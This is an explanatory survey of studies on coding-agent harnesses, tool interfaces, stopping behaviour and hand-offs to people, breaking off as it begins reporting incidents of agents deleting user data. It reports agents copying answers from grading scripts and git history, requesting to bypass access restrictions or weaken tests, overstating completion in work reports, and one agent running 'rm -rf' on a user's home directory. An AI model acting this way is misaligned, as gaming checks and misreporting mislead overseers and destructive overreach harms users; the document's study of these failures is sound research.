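Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent because they thought the Linux shell suited people better than it suited language models. Many shell commands have dozens of options, a search can return pages of irrelevant lines, and a bad edit can go unnoticed. In 2024 they ran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports, once with only a shell and once with added commands for viewing, searching and editing files.

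The introduction to the SWE-agent paper reports a gain of 10.7 percentage points over the default shell. SWE-agent solved 18.0 percent of the tasks with a demonstration (a worked example in the prompt). The shell agent solved 11.0 percent with a demonstration and 7.3 percent without one, so the 10.7-point figure compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to the shell agent without one. The gain is 7.0 points when both agents have a demonstration and 9.0 points when neither does.

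Yang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time:

- **Editing.** The `edit` command replaces a range of lines and shows the result. A linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, rejects edits that introduce syntax errors. Without the linter the score fell from 18.0 to 15.0 percent. Without the whole command it fell to 10.3 percent, because the agent had to rewrite entire files or use `sed`.
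- **Searching.** The search commands list matches briefly and ask for a narrower query if there are more than 50. Removing them cost 2.3 points. A version that showed matches one by one, as editors for people do, cost 6.0 points, because the agent tended to look through every match.
- **Viewing.** The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. With 30 lines the score was 14.3 percent, and with the whole file it was 12.7 percent.
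- **History.** The harness cuts all but the last five outputs to a single line each. Keeping the full history lowered the score to 15.0 percent.

The editor mattered most. An agent with all the other special commands but no `edit` did slightly worse than the agent with only a shell. Removing search reduced the number of solved tasks by seven out of 300, which could be chance. Purpose-built tools can also hurt performance, since the agent did worse with the one-by-one search than with no search tool.

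### The case for a plain shell

Some of the same researchers later built mini-SWE-agent without the special commands. In its project description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, they write that they emphasized special interfaces in 2024 but that, with more capable models, "a lot of this is not needed at all". A model that writes shell code fluently can search for a line, change it and run the test in one action, where special commands would take three. It can also write a small program for any edit that `sed` handles badly.

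The main evidence for this view is the bash-only leaderboard, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench team created it to compare models and says it does not tune the setup for higher scores. Mini-SWE-agent reached 65 percent in July 2025. In February 2026, the leading model was Claude Opus 4.5 with 76.8 percent (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports newer runs with the same harness, in which Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2 percent by September 1, 2026. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores leave little room for improvement.

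A strong model can therefore repair nearly all of these bugs without a special editor. The tasks come from public projects, so some models may have seen the fixes during training. The leaderboard also can't show whether the same models would do better with more tools. As Willison notes, it uses the same prompt for every model, so it doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses.

Vals AI also ran a few models in commercial products. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 percent in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 solved 82.6 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 percent in Codex. Both models did better with mini-SWE-agent's plain shell, but this may be because they worked longer there. The Claude Code runs took about two minutes on average, compared with nine in mini-SWE-agent, and cost a third as much. The Codex runs were also much shorter and cheaper.

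The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, got the opposite result on a harder set of 731 repair tasks. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Codex and in Terminus 2, all at a very high reasoning setting. Codex led by 4.2 points with the full model, 12.4 with mini and 14.7 with nano. The smaller gap with the full model fits the argument that stronger models need less help. OpenAI may also have trained its models on the way Codex presents its tools, which would give Codex an advantage that has little to do with the tools themselves.

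### Changing the tools inside one harness

A better test adds or removes tools within a single harness. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built two versions of such a harness for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. One version offers bash and seven tools for working with files and web pages. The other offers only bash for this work. They ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, whose names give the number of parameters in billions, and one Mistral model. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

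| Model | SWE-bench Verified, tools and bash | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, tools and bash | Terminal-Bench 2.1, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

Within the Nemotron family, the special tools helped the smallest model a lot and slightly hindered the largest. With bash alone, the largest model also cost 53 percent less to run on SWE-bench Verified. Its median largest edit was 54 lines instead of 18, and it returned less often to files it had already edited.

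The smallest model kept calling tools that the bash-only version didn't have, and 66 percent of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such calls. Its low score therefore reflects a habit from training as well as weak shell skills.

In Fan and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, 32.8 percent of Mistral's runs with only bash ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2 percent with special tools. Something other than the lack of special tools, perhaps the instructions in the bash-only version, probably caused much of the loss. The model can evidently repair code through a shell, since Vals AI measured 66.4 percent for Mistral Medium 3.5 on the same benchmark in mini-SWE-agent.

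Fan and colleagues point out that removing the tools also changed the instructions and took away two safeguards: an automatic check of edited Python files and a rule that the agent must read a file before changing it. They ran each task once per version. On the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, the difference was statistically significant only for the smallest model.

The best evidence for strong models comes from office work. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with chat, shared files and project-management services, and APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law. They compared bash with a catalogue of typed tools, each with a fixed name and defined fields, such as one for sending a chat message.

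Agents with only bash scored 24.6 points higher than agents with only the typed tools on TheAgentCompany and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents, and used 19 to 72 percent fewer tokens. Adding the typed tools to bash changed the score by −0.6 and −0.2 points, respectively. The 95 percent confidence intervals for both changes have an upper limit of +1.9 points, so these tools are unlikely to provide a large average benefit once the agent has a shell. The gap between bash alone and the typed tools alone is harder to interpret, because Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, and an agent with a shell could reach service functions that those tools did not cover. A more complete set of tools might have scored higher.

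Mak and colleagues also let the model write short programs that could call the typed tools but not a shell. This used fewer tokens than calling the tools one at a time, but scored 21.2 and 7.7 points below bash. They still recommend this approach where an organisation's rules permit only approved actions. Control is perhaps the best remaining argument for giving strong models special tools. A tool catalogue without a shell can exclude commands such as `cat ~/.ssh/id_rsa` by leaving out any tool that could read the file.

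A shell also gives an agent more ways to cheat on a test. While developing their experiment, Mak and colleagues saw agents with a shell take answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. They blocked both routes before the runs they report. CAIS found agents searching a project's git history for the fix, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub. Without such precautions, some of the shell's lead in a comparison may come from copied answers.

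Adding even one tool can change other parts of an agent's behavior. Engländer and colleagues also planted solutions in SWE-bench Verified and added a file-editing tool to bash for two models in two harnesses. The editor raised the success rate in all four combinations of model and harness, with and without the planted solutions. It also made agents less likely to use a solution they had found. For one model, the likelihood of using it fell by 14 to 48 percent, depending on the harness.

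The agents that used the solution did so at about the same point in the run, at a median of step 18 with the editor and step 15 without it, so the editor didn't just delay them. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editing tool goes straight to editing, while an agent with only bash has to look around first. In the web-application example, an agent with an editor might fix `app.py` sooner but miss a note in the same directory about how to start the server.

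### Complete harnesses on the same tasks

Most comparisons involve whole harnesses. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used models to turn 80,870 terminal sessions that people had recorded and shared online into 1,530 tasks with tests. They checked 200 by hand and used these to compare eight models in Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 62.5 percent, and MiniMax M2.7 came last with 49.0 percent. These results are from May 2026, and newer models would probably score higher.

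They also ran three of the models in other harnesses, for a total of six. In some runs the test system failed before the agent could start, so the table gives the pass rate with and without those runs.

| Model | Harness | Passed (%) | Passed, without failed starts (%) | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminus 2 | 62.5 | 64.8 | $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 58.0 | 60.7 | $0.91 |
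| Claude Opus 4.7 | mini-SWE-agent | 52.0 | 59.8 | $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 45.0 | 57.3 | $4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus 2 | 55.0 | 57.0 | $0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 56.0 | 59.6 | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2 | 53.5 | 56.6 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 48.5 | 56.1 | $1.33 |

With Claude Opus 4.7, the harnesses' raw scores are 17.5 points apart, but the gap falls to 7.5 points when failed starts are excluded. The test system supports Terminus 2 directly, so the other harnesses failed to start more often. The corrected scores are also imperfect because they exclude different tasks for each harness, and the OpenHands score covers only about 157 of the 200 tasks. The cost per pass differs by a factor of eight. Chu and colleagues conclude that harnesses affect cost more than they affect the best a model can do, and their data support this for the harnesses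 they tried.

The tasks gave Terminus 2 little chance to operate interactive programs, because Chu and colleagues had removed recordings that involved full-screen programs such as `vim`.

Special tools can also help from inside the shell if the agent knows about them. In 55.3 percent of the failed runs, the agent never used a specialised program that the reference solution relied on. One agent spent 56 turns building a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents, byte by byte, although two programs for making such files were already installed. A harness that offered these programs as tools would have listed them for the model. But the solutions to the full benchmark use 1,280 different commands, and describing them all in the prompt would take up much of the context window.

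Bin and colleagues compared SWE-agent, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, using two versions of DeepSeek V4. SWE-agent did best with both models on both sets of tasks. With the smaller model, it solved 76 percent of the 80 tasks in Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, while OpenHands solved 69 percent and mini-SWE-agent 59 percent. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent solved 59 percent, but mini-SWE-agent came second with 56 percent and OpenHands third with 52 percent.

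Yang and colleagues also used SWE-bench Lite in 2024. On that set, SWE-agent led a shell-only agent by 7 points with GPT-4 Turbo. With the DeepSeek model it leads by 3 points, which could be chance. The smaller lead fits the claim that stronger models need less help. The lead of 17.5 points on the other 80 tasks is statistically significant and does not fit that claim. It is evidence against the view that special commands no longer matter.

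Bin and colleagues describe one of the 80 tasks, which was to fix a bug in the code checker RuboCop while keeping a certain kind of argument valid. With SWE-agent, the agent met this requirement and passed. With mini-SWE-agent, it changed an existing test despite the requirement, and with OpenHands, it made the exception too broad. It isn't obvious that a special editing command would have prevented either mistake.

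Agents also don't always use the interface that an experiment gives them. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares ordinary commands with tools supplied through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. It covers seven harnesses and one software task. In the main runs, 3 of 19 failed with each kind of interface. The cost ratio in matched runs varied too widely, from 0.43 to 29, to show which was cheaper. Only 6 of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively, so comparing runs by assigned interface partly compares agents that did the same thing.

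### Why the interface is hard to isolate

A difference between two whole harnesses can come from their prompts, memory, time limits or finish rules as well as from the interface. Gemini 2.5 Pro's range of 19 to 40 percent in Zhao and colleagues' recorded runs could also come from any of these.

A harness's other features can matter more than its interface. Engländer and colleagues ran one model in two harnesses with bash as its only working tool. It solved 46.9 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in Terminus and 25.2 percent in SWE-agent. Special editing or search tools can't explain this gap of almost 22 points, because neither version had any. The harnesses still differed in how the model finished a task, because SWE-agent kept a separate tool for submitting the work.

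Memory has an even larger effect when the context window is small. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Mistral Medium 3.5 solved 12.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified in Fan and colleagues' harness when nothing shortened the history, and 63 to 66 percent with any of four methods of shortening it. At 128,000 tokens the difference almost disappeared. A planning tool nearly doubled the score of the smallest Nemotron model, from 13.6 to 25.2 percent, but slightly lowered the largest model's score. If two products differ both in their editor and in how they shorten the history, a comparison on long tasks may mostly measure the effect of the shortening.

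Comparing whole products is still useful for someone who has to choose one. *Matching Matters* (Chi, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each pairing of model and command-line harness on quality and cost together, with attention to expensive runs that achieve nothing. Such a score can help a company choose between Codex and Claude Code, but a developer can't use it to work out whether adding an editing command to either one would help.

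Bin and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the model, interface and harness separately on identical tasks. Testing every combination requires many runs. If the interface, prompt, memory, time limit and finish rule each have two versions, there are 2^5 = 32 possible harnesses, and running each once on 500 tasks takes 16,000 runs per model. Changing one feature at a time from a common starting point takes only six harnesses, or 3,000 runs per model, but it misses cases where one feature's effect depends on another. For example, an editor that prints the changed lines may help less if the harness soon removes that output from the history.

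## Experiments on when agents stop

In the web-application example, `app.py` was correct after step 2, but the run lasted until step 6. Grading only the finished run would not reveal this delay, or whether an agent had a correct file and later broke it. Researchers who study stopping therefore grade the work at many points in a run, without showing the agent the grades.

### Steps after the correct patch

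*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured how long coding agents keep working after their changes to a project's files (the patch) are correct. A program between the agent and the model saved the patch after every step, while the agent was waiting for the model's reply. After each run, the researchers tested every distinct patch with the benchmark's hidden tests. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement couldn't influence when it stopped.

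If a run ends after *S* steps and the patch first passes the hidden tests at step *F*, the termination lag is *S* − *F* steps. As a share of the run, it is

(*S* − *F*)/*S*.

An agent that has a correct patch at step 10 but stops at step 50 has a lag of 40 steps, or 80 percent of the run. Each step resends the history, so the lag accounts for an even larger share of the tokens, about 96 percent if every step adds the same amount of text.

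The table gives medians for solved runs in OpenHands. SWE-bench Multilingual is a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Each column has its own median, so the figures in a row don't add up exactly.

| Model | Benchmark | First correct patch (step) | End of run (step) | Lag (steps) | Lag (% of run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 30 | 48 | 16 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 34 | 54 | 18 | 37 |
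| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 38 | 95 | 57 | 60 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 50 | 108 | 56 | 54 |

The lag also appeared in two commercial models on SWE-bench Verified. It was 54 percent of the run for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36 percent for GPT-6 Luna, but their runs were short, so the lag was only 10 and 6 steps. Qwen3-Coder's lag was 37 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 35 percent in OpenHands, so the harness made little difference for this model.

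In runs that reached a correct patch at any point, the first edit to the source code already passed the hidden tests in 38 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The highest figure was for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified. But that model solved only 43.8 percent of the tasks, so if it had always submitted its first edit without checking it, it would have been correct in roughly 36 percent of all runs.

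Agents spent 48 to 63 percent of the extra steps on verification, such as running tests or building the project, and another 15 to 29 percent on reading files and searching. Further edits to the source were rare for most models, but in 1 to 8 percent of the runs that had a correct patch, the agent later broke it and never repaired it. These runs count as ordinary failures in the final score. Laguna-XS.2 was the least stable on SWE-bench Multilingual, where it broke and repaired its patch in 31 percent of the runs that had a correct one and broke it permanently in 8 percent.

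If every run had stopped at step *F*, the agents would have saved every later step and lost no solved task. But only someone with the hidden tests knows where *F* is. The lag is therefore an upper limit on what better stopping could save, and some of it is necessary work. In the web-application example, the lag is 4 of 6 steps, or 67 percent, but the agent needed some of those steps to start the server and run the test so that it could know its edit worked.

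### Stopping when the agent's own tests pass

A usable stopping rule must rely on what the agent can see, such as the results of its own tests. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tried such rules on about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models in mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. They reran the recorded commands without calling the model, graded the intermediate patches with the hidden tests and calculated the run's cost up to each command. A rule that only ends a run early can't change anything before the stopping point, so the recording shows what the agent would have submitted.

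Replay also removes much of the chance variation that weakens comparisons between separate runs. Detecting a 2-percentage-point change in the success rate would take 56 tasks with replay but 1,184 with new runs, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

They compared two main rules:

- **First pass:** submit the patch as soon as the agent runs the project's tests and they pass.
- **Twice passed:** wait until the tests have passed twice on the same patch.

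In mini-SWE-agent, the main model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands after its first passing test. These commands accounted for 42 percent of the cost of those runs. In 80 to 87 percent of those runs, the model then submitted the patch it already had when the test passed.

In 386 new runs, the twice-passed rule cut costs by 22.8 percent and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point. Yang, Xue and colleagues had decided beforehand that, to show the rule preserved quality, the 95 percent confidence interval must exclude a loss of more than 2 points. It did not, so the real loss could be negligible or more than 2 points. First-pass stopping cut costs by 24 to 31 percent but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 points.

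An earlier analysis of the same 386 runs had found no loss and passed the test. It collected each patch with a plain `git diff`, which leaves out changes already staged with `git add`, so some patches looked empty and counted as failures. Correcting the scores raised the success rate of full runs, which made stopping early look worse by comparison.

#### Why the loss depends on the harness

Stopping early changes the outcome only if the agent would have gone on to change the patch. Yang, Xue and colleagues write the change in the success rate as

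Δ*Q* = −*r* · *u* · *δ*.

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those runs in which the agent would have submitted a different patch, and *δ* is the net number of repairs (repairs minus breakages) per changed patch.

Take invented values of *r* = 0.9, *u* = 0.4 and *δ* = 0.08. Out of 1,000 runs, the rule stops 900. In 360 of these the agent would have changed its patch, perhaps repairing 50 and breaking 21. The rule therefore loses a net 29 solved tasks, and the success rate falls by 2.9 points:

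−0.9 × 0.4 × 0.08 = −0.0288.

Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent came close to these values. The twice-passed rule stopped 88 percent of the runs, the agent would have changed 40 percent of those patches, and *δ* was 0.08. The rule saved 54.2 percent of the cost and lost 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, *δ* was almost the same (0.07), but the agent would have changed only 10 percent of the patches. Over all the recorded mini-SWE-agent runs, including those used to design the rule, the rule lost 0.3 points.

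With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *δ* was negative because the later changes broke more patches than they repaired. Stopping early raised the model's success rate by 0.9 points. The rule could rarely apply to other models. It never stopped Qwen3-Coder, which ran a recognisable test command only 34 times in 230 runs and usually checked its work with its own scripts.

A developer can measure *r* and *u* on ordinary runs but needs hidden tests to measure *δ*. If an agent almost never changes its patch after a pass, stopping it there is fairly safe whatever *δ* is. If it often changes its patch, the developer needs to find out whether the changes help.

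#### Asking, judging and training

The simplest alternative is to let the agent decide when to stop. When a test first passed, Yang, Xue and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether it would submit now. It answered yes in only 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases, and usually ran its next check without answering. In 61 to 72 percent of the cases where it continued, its patch already passed the hidden tests. Telling the agent in the prompt to submit once the relevant tests passed cut the cost by only 8.4 percent.

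A second copy of the model, acting as a judge that saw only the bug report, the patch and the passing test, did somewhat better. Stopping at its first approval saved 14.0 percent. On the same runs, stopping after two passes saved 20.8 percent for the same drop in the success rate. The judge was cautious, asking for more work on 160 of 272 patches that were already correct.

Training the model to stop worked better than asking it to. The researchers trained it on its own runs, each cut off at the point where its tests had passed twice. Across six versions of this training, the agent's costs fell by an average of 30 percent and its success rate by 1.2 points, though a loss of more than 2 points was again possible. A version trained to stop at randomly chosen commands solved only 2.2 percent of its tasks, so the model had to learn to connect stopping with the test results.

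A fixed limit on the number of turns does worse than any of these because it doesn't depend on the state of the work. A limit that three-quarters of ordinary runs would stay within cut costs by 13 to 21 percent but lowered uncorrected scores by 8 to 16 points.

With full knowledge of the hidden tests, one could save about 75 percent of the cost of running Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. Stopping successful runs as soon as the patch is correct would account for 39 percentage points, and abandoning hopeless runs at the start would account for the other 36. A rule based on passing tests can't achieve the second saving, because the agent would need to recognise that it is going to fail.

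### When the agent needs outside help

Sometimes the agent can gather good evidence that it can't finish. Suppose `app.py` belongs to the administrator account and the agent may only read it. An attempt to edit the file fails with a permission error, and `ls -l app.py` lists the administrator as the owner. Together, these results show that someone else has to restore the agent's write access.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark called ImpasseBench from such situations. They took 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects and added twelve kinds of blocker:

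- Six need outside help, for example a read-only file system or a missing package that the agent can't install.
- Three prevent testing but still allow useful edits, so the agent should save its repair and report that it is untested.
- Two are temporary. In one of them, the sandbox refuses two calls and then recovers.
- In the last, the reported bug is already absent, and the agent should say so.

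This mixture penalises both agents that give up at the first error and agents that never give up. For each blocker that isn't temporary, a fixed rule defines which command results are sufficient evidence. For the protected file, the results must show a refused edit and either the file's ownership or a refused attempt to change its permissions. The researchers could then count what an agent did after it had sufficient evidence.

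Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each with a budget of 80 steps. When agents had no special hand-off tool and faced a blocker that needed outside help, they gathered enough evidence to stop in 98.6 percent of runs, typically within the first eight steps, but used up the whole budget in 33.5 percent. The budget was ample for normal work, since only 1.5 percent of runs without a blocker reached a limit.

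The agents could have stopped honestly, because the finish action had one field for reporting that the work was unverified and another for the reason. Chen, Zhao and colleagues then ran the same tasks with an added tool that hands the task to a person. To use it, the agent fills in a ticket describing the blocker, the evidence, what it has tried and what help it needs, and the run ends.

The table covers the six blockers that need outside help. The harness ended almost all runs in the middle columns at the 80-step limit.

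| Model | Stopped by the harness, no hand-off tool (%) | Stopped by the harness, with the tool (%) | Handed to a person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 25.8 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1 | 13.8 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8 | 12.2 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 0.5 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |
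| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 |

Four models account for nearly all the runs that used up their budget, so the average of one run in three doesn't describe a typical model. The GPT-5.6 models always stopped on their own, but the tool still helped them stop sooner.

The main comparison uses the 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent gathered enough evidence both with and without the tool. In these pairs, the tool cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0 to 6.7 percent and the average number of further calls from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs with undesired requests fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. Undesired requests are attempts to get around access restrictions or weaken the project's tests, including attempts the system refused.

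Every undesired request came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. This timing is weak evidence that persistence caused the requests, because most steps came after that point anyway, and an agent has no reason to work around a blocker before it meets one. Undesired requests fell when agents could hand over the task, which is much better evidence. However, Chen, Zhao and colleagues always added the handover tool and its instructions together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. A clearer instruction to use the existing finish action might have achieved part of the reduction.

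The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. Ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, ended in a hand-off without a repair, even though the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls. A harness could reduce this risk by retrying a failed connection a few times before letting the agent hand over the task.

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, so the researchers added a monitor. When the harness detected a combination of results that suggested a blocker, such as a refused edit, an administrator's file and a refused permission change, it reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible and supplied a partly completed ticket. On 102 new tasks, this raised the share of blocked runs with an accepted hand-off from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. After an accepted hand-off, a script removed the blocker and the agent continued, so asking for help could lead to a finished repair.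 The share of successful repairs rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. On tasks without a blocker, the success rate hardly changed.

A hand-off ticket also has to give the next person enough information. GPT-5.6 Terra, judging tickets without knowing which model had written them, rated 74.1 percent of 3,149 sufficient. Nearly all of them described the blocker and the help needed, but 35.7 percent did not fully describe what the agent had already changed or tested. Terra rated its own tickets highest, and a model may favour its own style, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the finding that tickets often describe completed work incompletely. Adding a required field for completed work would be an easy improvement.

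### Stopping before the work is done

In other experiments, agents stopped with most of their time unused. *PaperBench* (2025) asked them to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, saying either that the work was complete or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve.

The researchers then removed the option to end the run, which has the same effect as a stop hook that always blocks. They also changed the prompts to encourage the agent to work in small pieces. The table gives the average scores in percent.

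| Model | Free to stop | Unable to stop, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |

The two OpenAI models improved greatly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got worse. The prompts and the stopping rule changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have kept its lead if they had removed only the option to stop.

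More time alone helped o1 only slightly. Its score rose from 24.4 to 26.0 percent when it worked for 36 hours instead of 12, and it made most of its progress in the first hour.

These are old models, but some newer agents also stop early. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents train small language models, researchers tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned the experiment because many agents stopped well before the tenth hour.

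The best current evidence comes from *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), which tested nine models on 69 long programming tasks, each divided into 5 to 15 stages with two to four hours per stage. Every stage builds on the code the agent wrote in the previous one, and hidden tests grade each stage separately. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8 percent of the stages, but completed all the stages of a task in only 18.5 percent of its attempts.

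Only 12 percent of the failed stages ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed stage used 24 to 37 percent of its time. To find out why the agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues classified a sample of 2,157 final reports:

- In 52 percent of failed stages, the agent reported the work complete and named no failing check or missing requirement.
- In 26 percent, it named specific shortcomings and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.
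- In 19 percent, there was no final report.
- In 3 percent, the agent gave the time limit as a reason.

The 26 percent are the clearest cases of stopping too early, because the agents knew work was unfinished and had time to continue. In the 52 percent, stopping may have been reasonable given what the agents believed. More time would have helped only if it had led them to a better check.

Within the same stage and model, successful sessions lasted about as long as failed ones, with a median ratio of 1.05. Simply forcing agents to work longer may therefore help little. Agents also stop early on long tasks outside programming. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle simulated cases on behalf of patients, 71 percent of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called the finish action with required work still open. Nearly all of these agents stopped partway through the work.

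Some tasks have no point at which the work is complete. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, in which better solutions earn higher scores up to an estimated ceiling. The agents had 4 to 18 hours and had to decide whether further improvement was worth the effort.

All six models tested with different time limits scored higher when they had more time. The Claude models stopped on their own after using about the same share of any limit, so they worked longer when the limit was longer, even though they had not been running out of time. The time limit a harness announces can therefore influence when an agent stops. Using a larger share of the time did not guarantee a better result. On the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra used 95 percent of its time and scored 44.2 percent, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 86 percent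 and scored 54.6 percent.

### False claims of success

An agent that stops too early often doesn't mention the problem in its final message. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, 57 percent of the stages that agents reported complete without naming a shortcoming failed the hidden tests, compared with 65 percent of all stages. Work with such a report was therefore only 8 percentage points more likely to be correct than work overall.

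Agents' reports of completion were more informative for some models than for others. With Claude Opus 5.5, 26 percent of the stages it reported complete had failed, compared with 43 percent of all its stages. With Grok 4.7, the figures were 82 and 86 percent, so its reports were almost useless as a signal of success. In *BABA-Bench*, 32 percent of the summaries that clearly claimed completion came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

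Most of these claims could come from an agent drawing too broad a conclusion from a real check, rather than from the fabricated evidence that Zhao and colleagues found in recorded runs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified the false claims in coding agents' reports and found that 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had put the changes on a different branch from the one the user's request concerned.

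Some agents also noticed signs of a fault but dismissed them. In a task on software for three-dimensional point data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed an invalid value where the documentation required zero. It wrongly accepted the value because the previous release's code gave the same result, and stopped with more than three hours left.

### How late and early stopping fit together

The findings that agents work too long and that they stop too soon need not conflict, because the studies looked at different runs. Cim and colleagues calculated the lag from solved runs, which by definition can't have stopped before the solution was ready. Zeng and colleagues examined why stages failed, and their stages were far longer and harder than most SWE-bench tasks.

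An agent's habit of stopping when its own checks pass could produce both results. Suppose an agent edits the code at step 10, spends 15 steps on checks and stops when they all pass. If the edit is correct, the last 15 of the 25 steps, or 60 percent of the run, count as lag. If the edit contains a mistake that the checks don't cover, the agent still stops at step 25, but this is too early and its claim of success is false. The agent sees the same passing checks in both cases, and only the hidden tests distinguish them.

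The blocked runs also fit this explanation. An agent that stops when its checks pass will keep going if a blocker prevents them from ever passing, unless it has another acceptable way to end the run. This would explain why the hand-off tool had such a large effect on the most persistent models, though the experiment did not test it directly.

An agent can be right to keep working after its own test passes, because it can't see the hidden tests. In the experiments by Yang, Xue and colleagues, the hidden tests failed in about 30 percent of the runs where the agent's own test had passed. Even when the agent ran the file or module where the hidden tests belonged, without those tests in it, 28 percent of the patches were wrong.

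The value of further checking depends on how often it leads to a repair. In 386 SWE-agent runs, the work after the first passing test repaired 24 faulty patches and broke 3 correct ones. Stopping at the first pass would have saved 59.9 percent of the cost and lowered the solve rate by 5.4 percentage points. If a full run costs one dollar, the extra work in 100 runs costs about $60 and produces about five more solved tasks, or roughly $11 for each. That is worthwhile for a company that would otherwise pay a programmer to find the same bug. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, the extra work reduced the number of solved tasks.

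Tests that an agent writes itself reflect its reading of the task, so they tend to confirm any misunderstanding. In *Multi-step SWE*, successful agents compared their work with something independent more often than failed ones. On a task about encrypted connections, a successful agent built an established suite of conformance tests from a local package store and fixed the faults it revealed, while a failed agent had tested only against one existing program.

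Public tests can also be too narrow. On a task about page layout, one agent passed every public test but mishandled floating elements, which text flows around. The public tests contained 2 cases with such elements, and the hidden tests contained 22. Rerunning the public tests would have added steps to the agent's run without finding the mistake.

In the web-application example, running `pytest test_app.py` again on the same file would likewise add almost no information. Requesting the page with `curl localhost:5000` and reading the numbers takes just as long and could reveal that the test checked only whether the page loads.

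## Reports of damage from agents' commands

An agent that mistakes one directory for another on a developer's own computer can destroy years of files, while the same mistake in a benchmark only fails a task in a disposable container. Four reports from 2026 have enough detail to trace the damage back to the user's request. In all four, the user had not asked the agent to delete the data that was lost, and the agent chose to delete it as a step towards something else.

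### A home directory taken for a misplaced backup

In August, a Reddit user named Ecstatic-Big5126 asked Claude Opus 5 to make a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it with this command:

```
rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"
```

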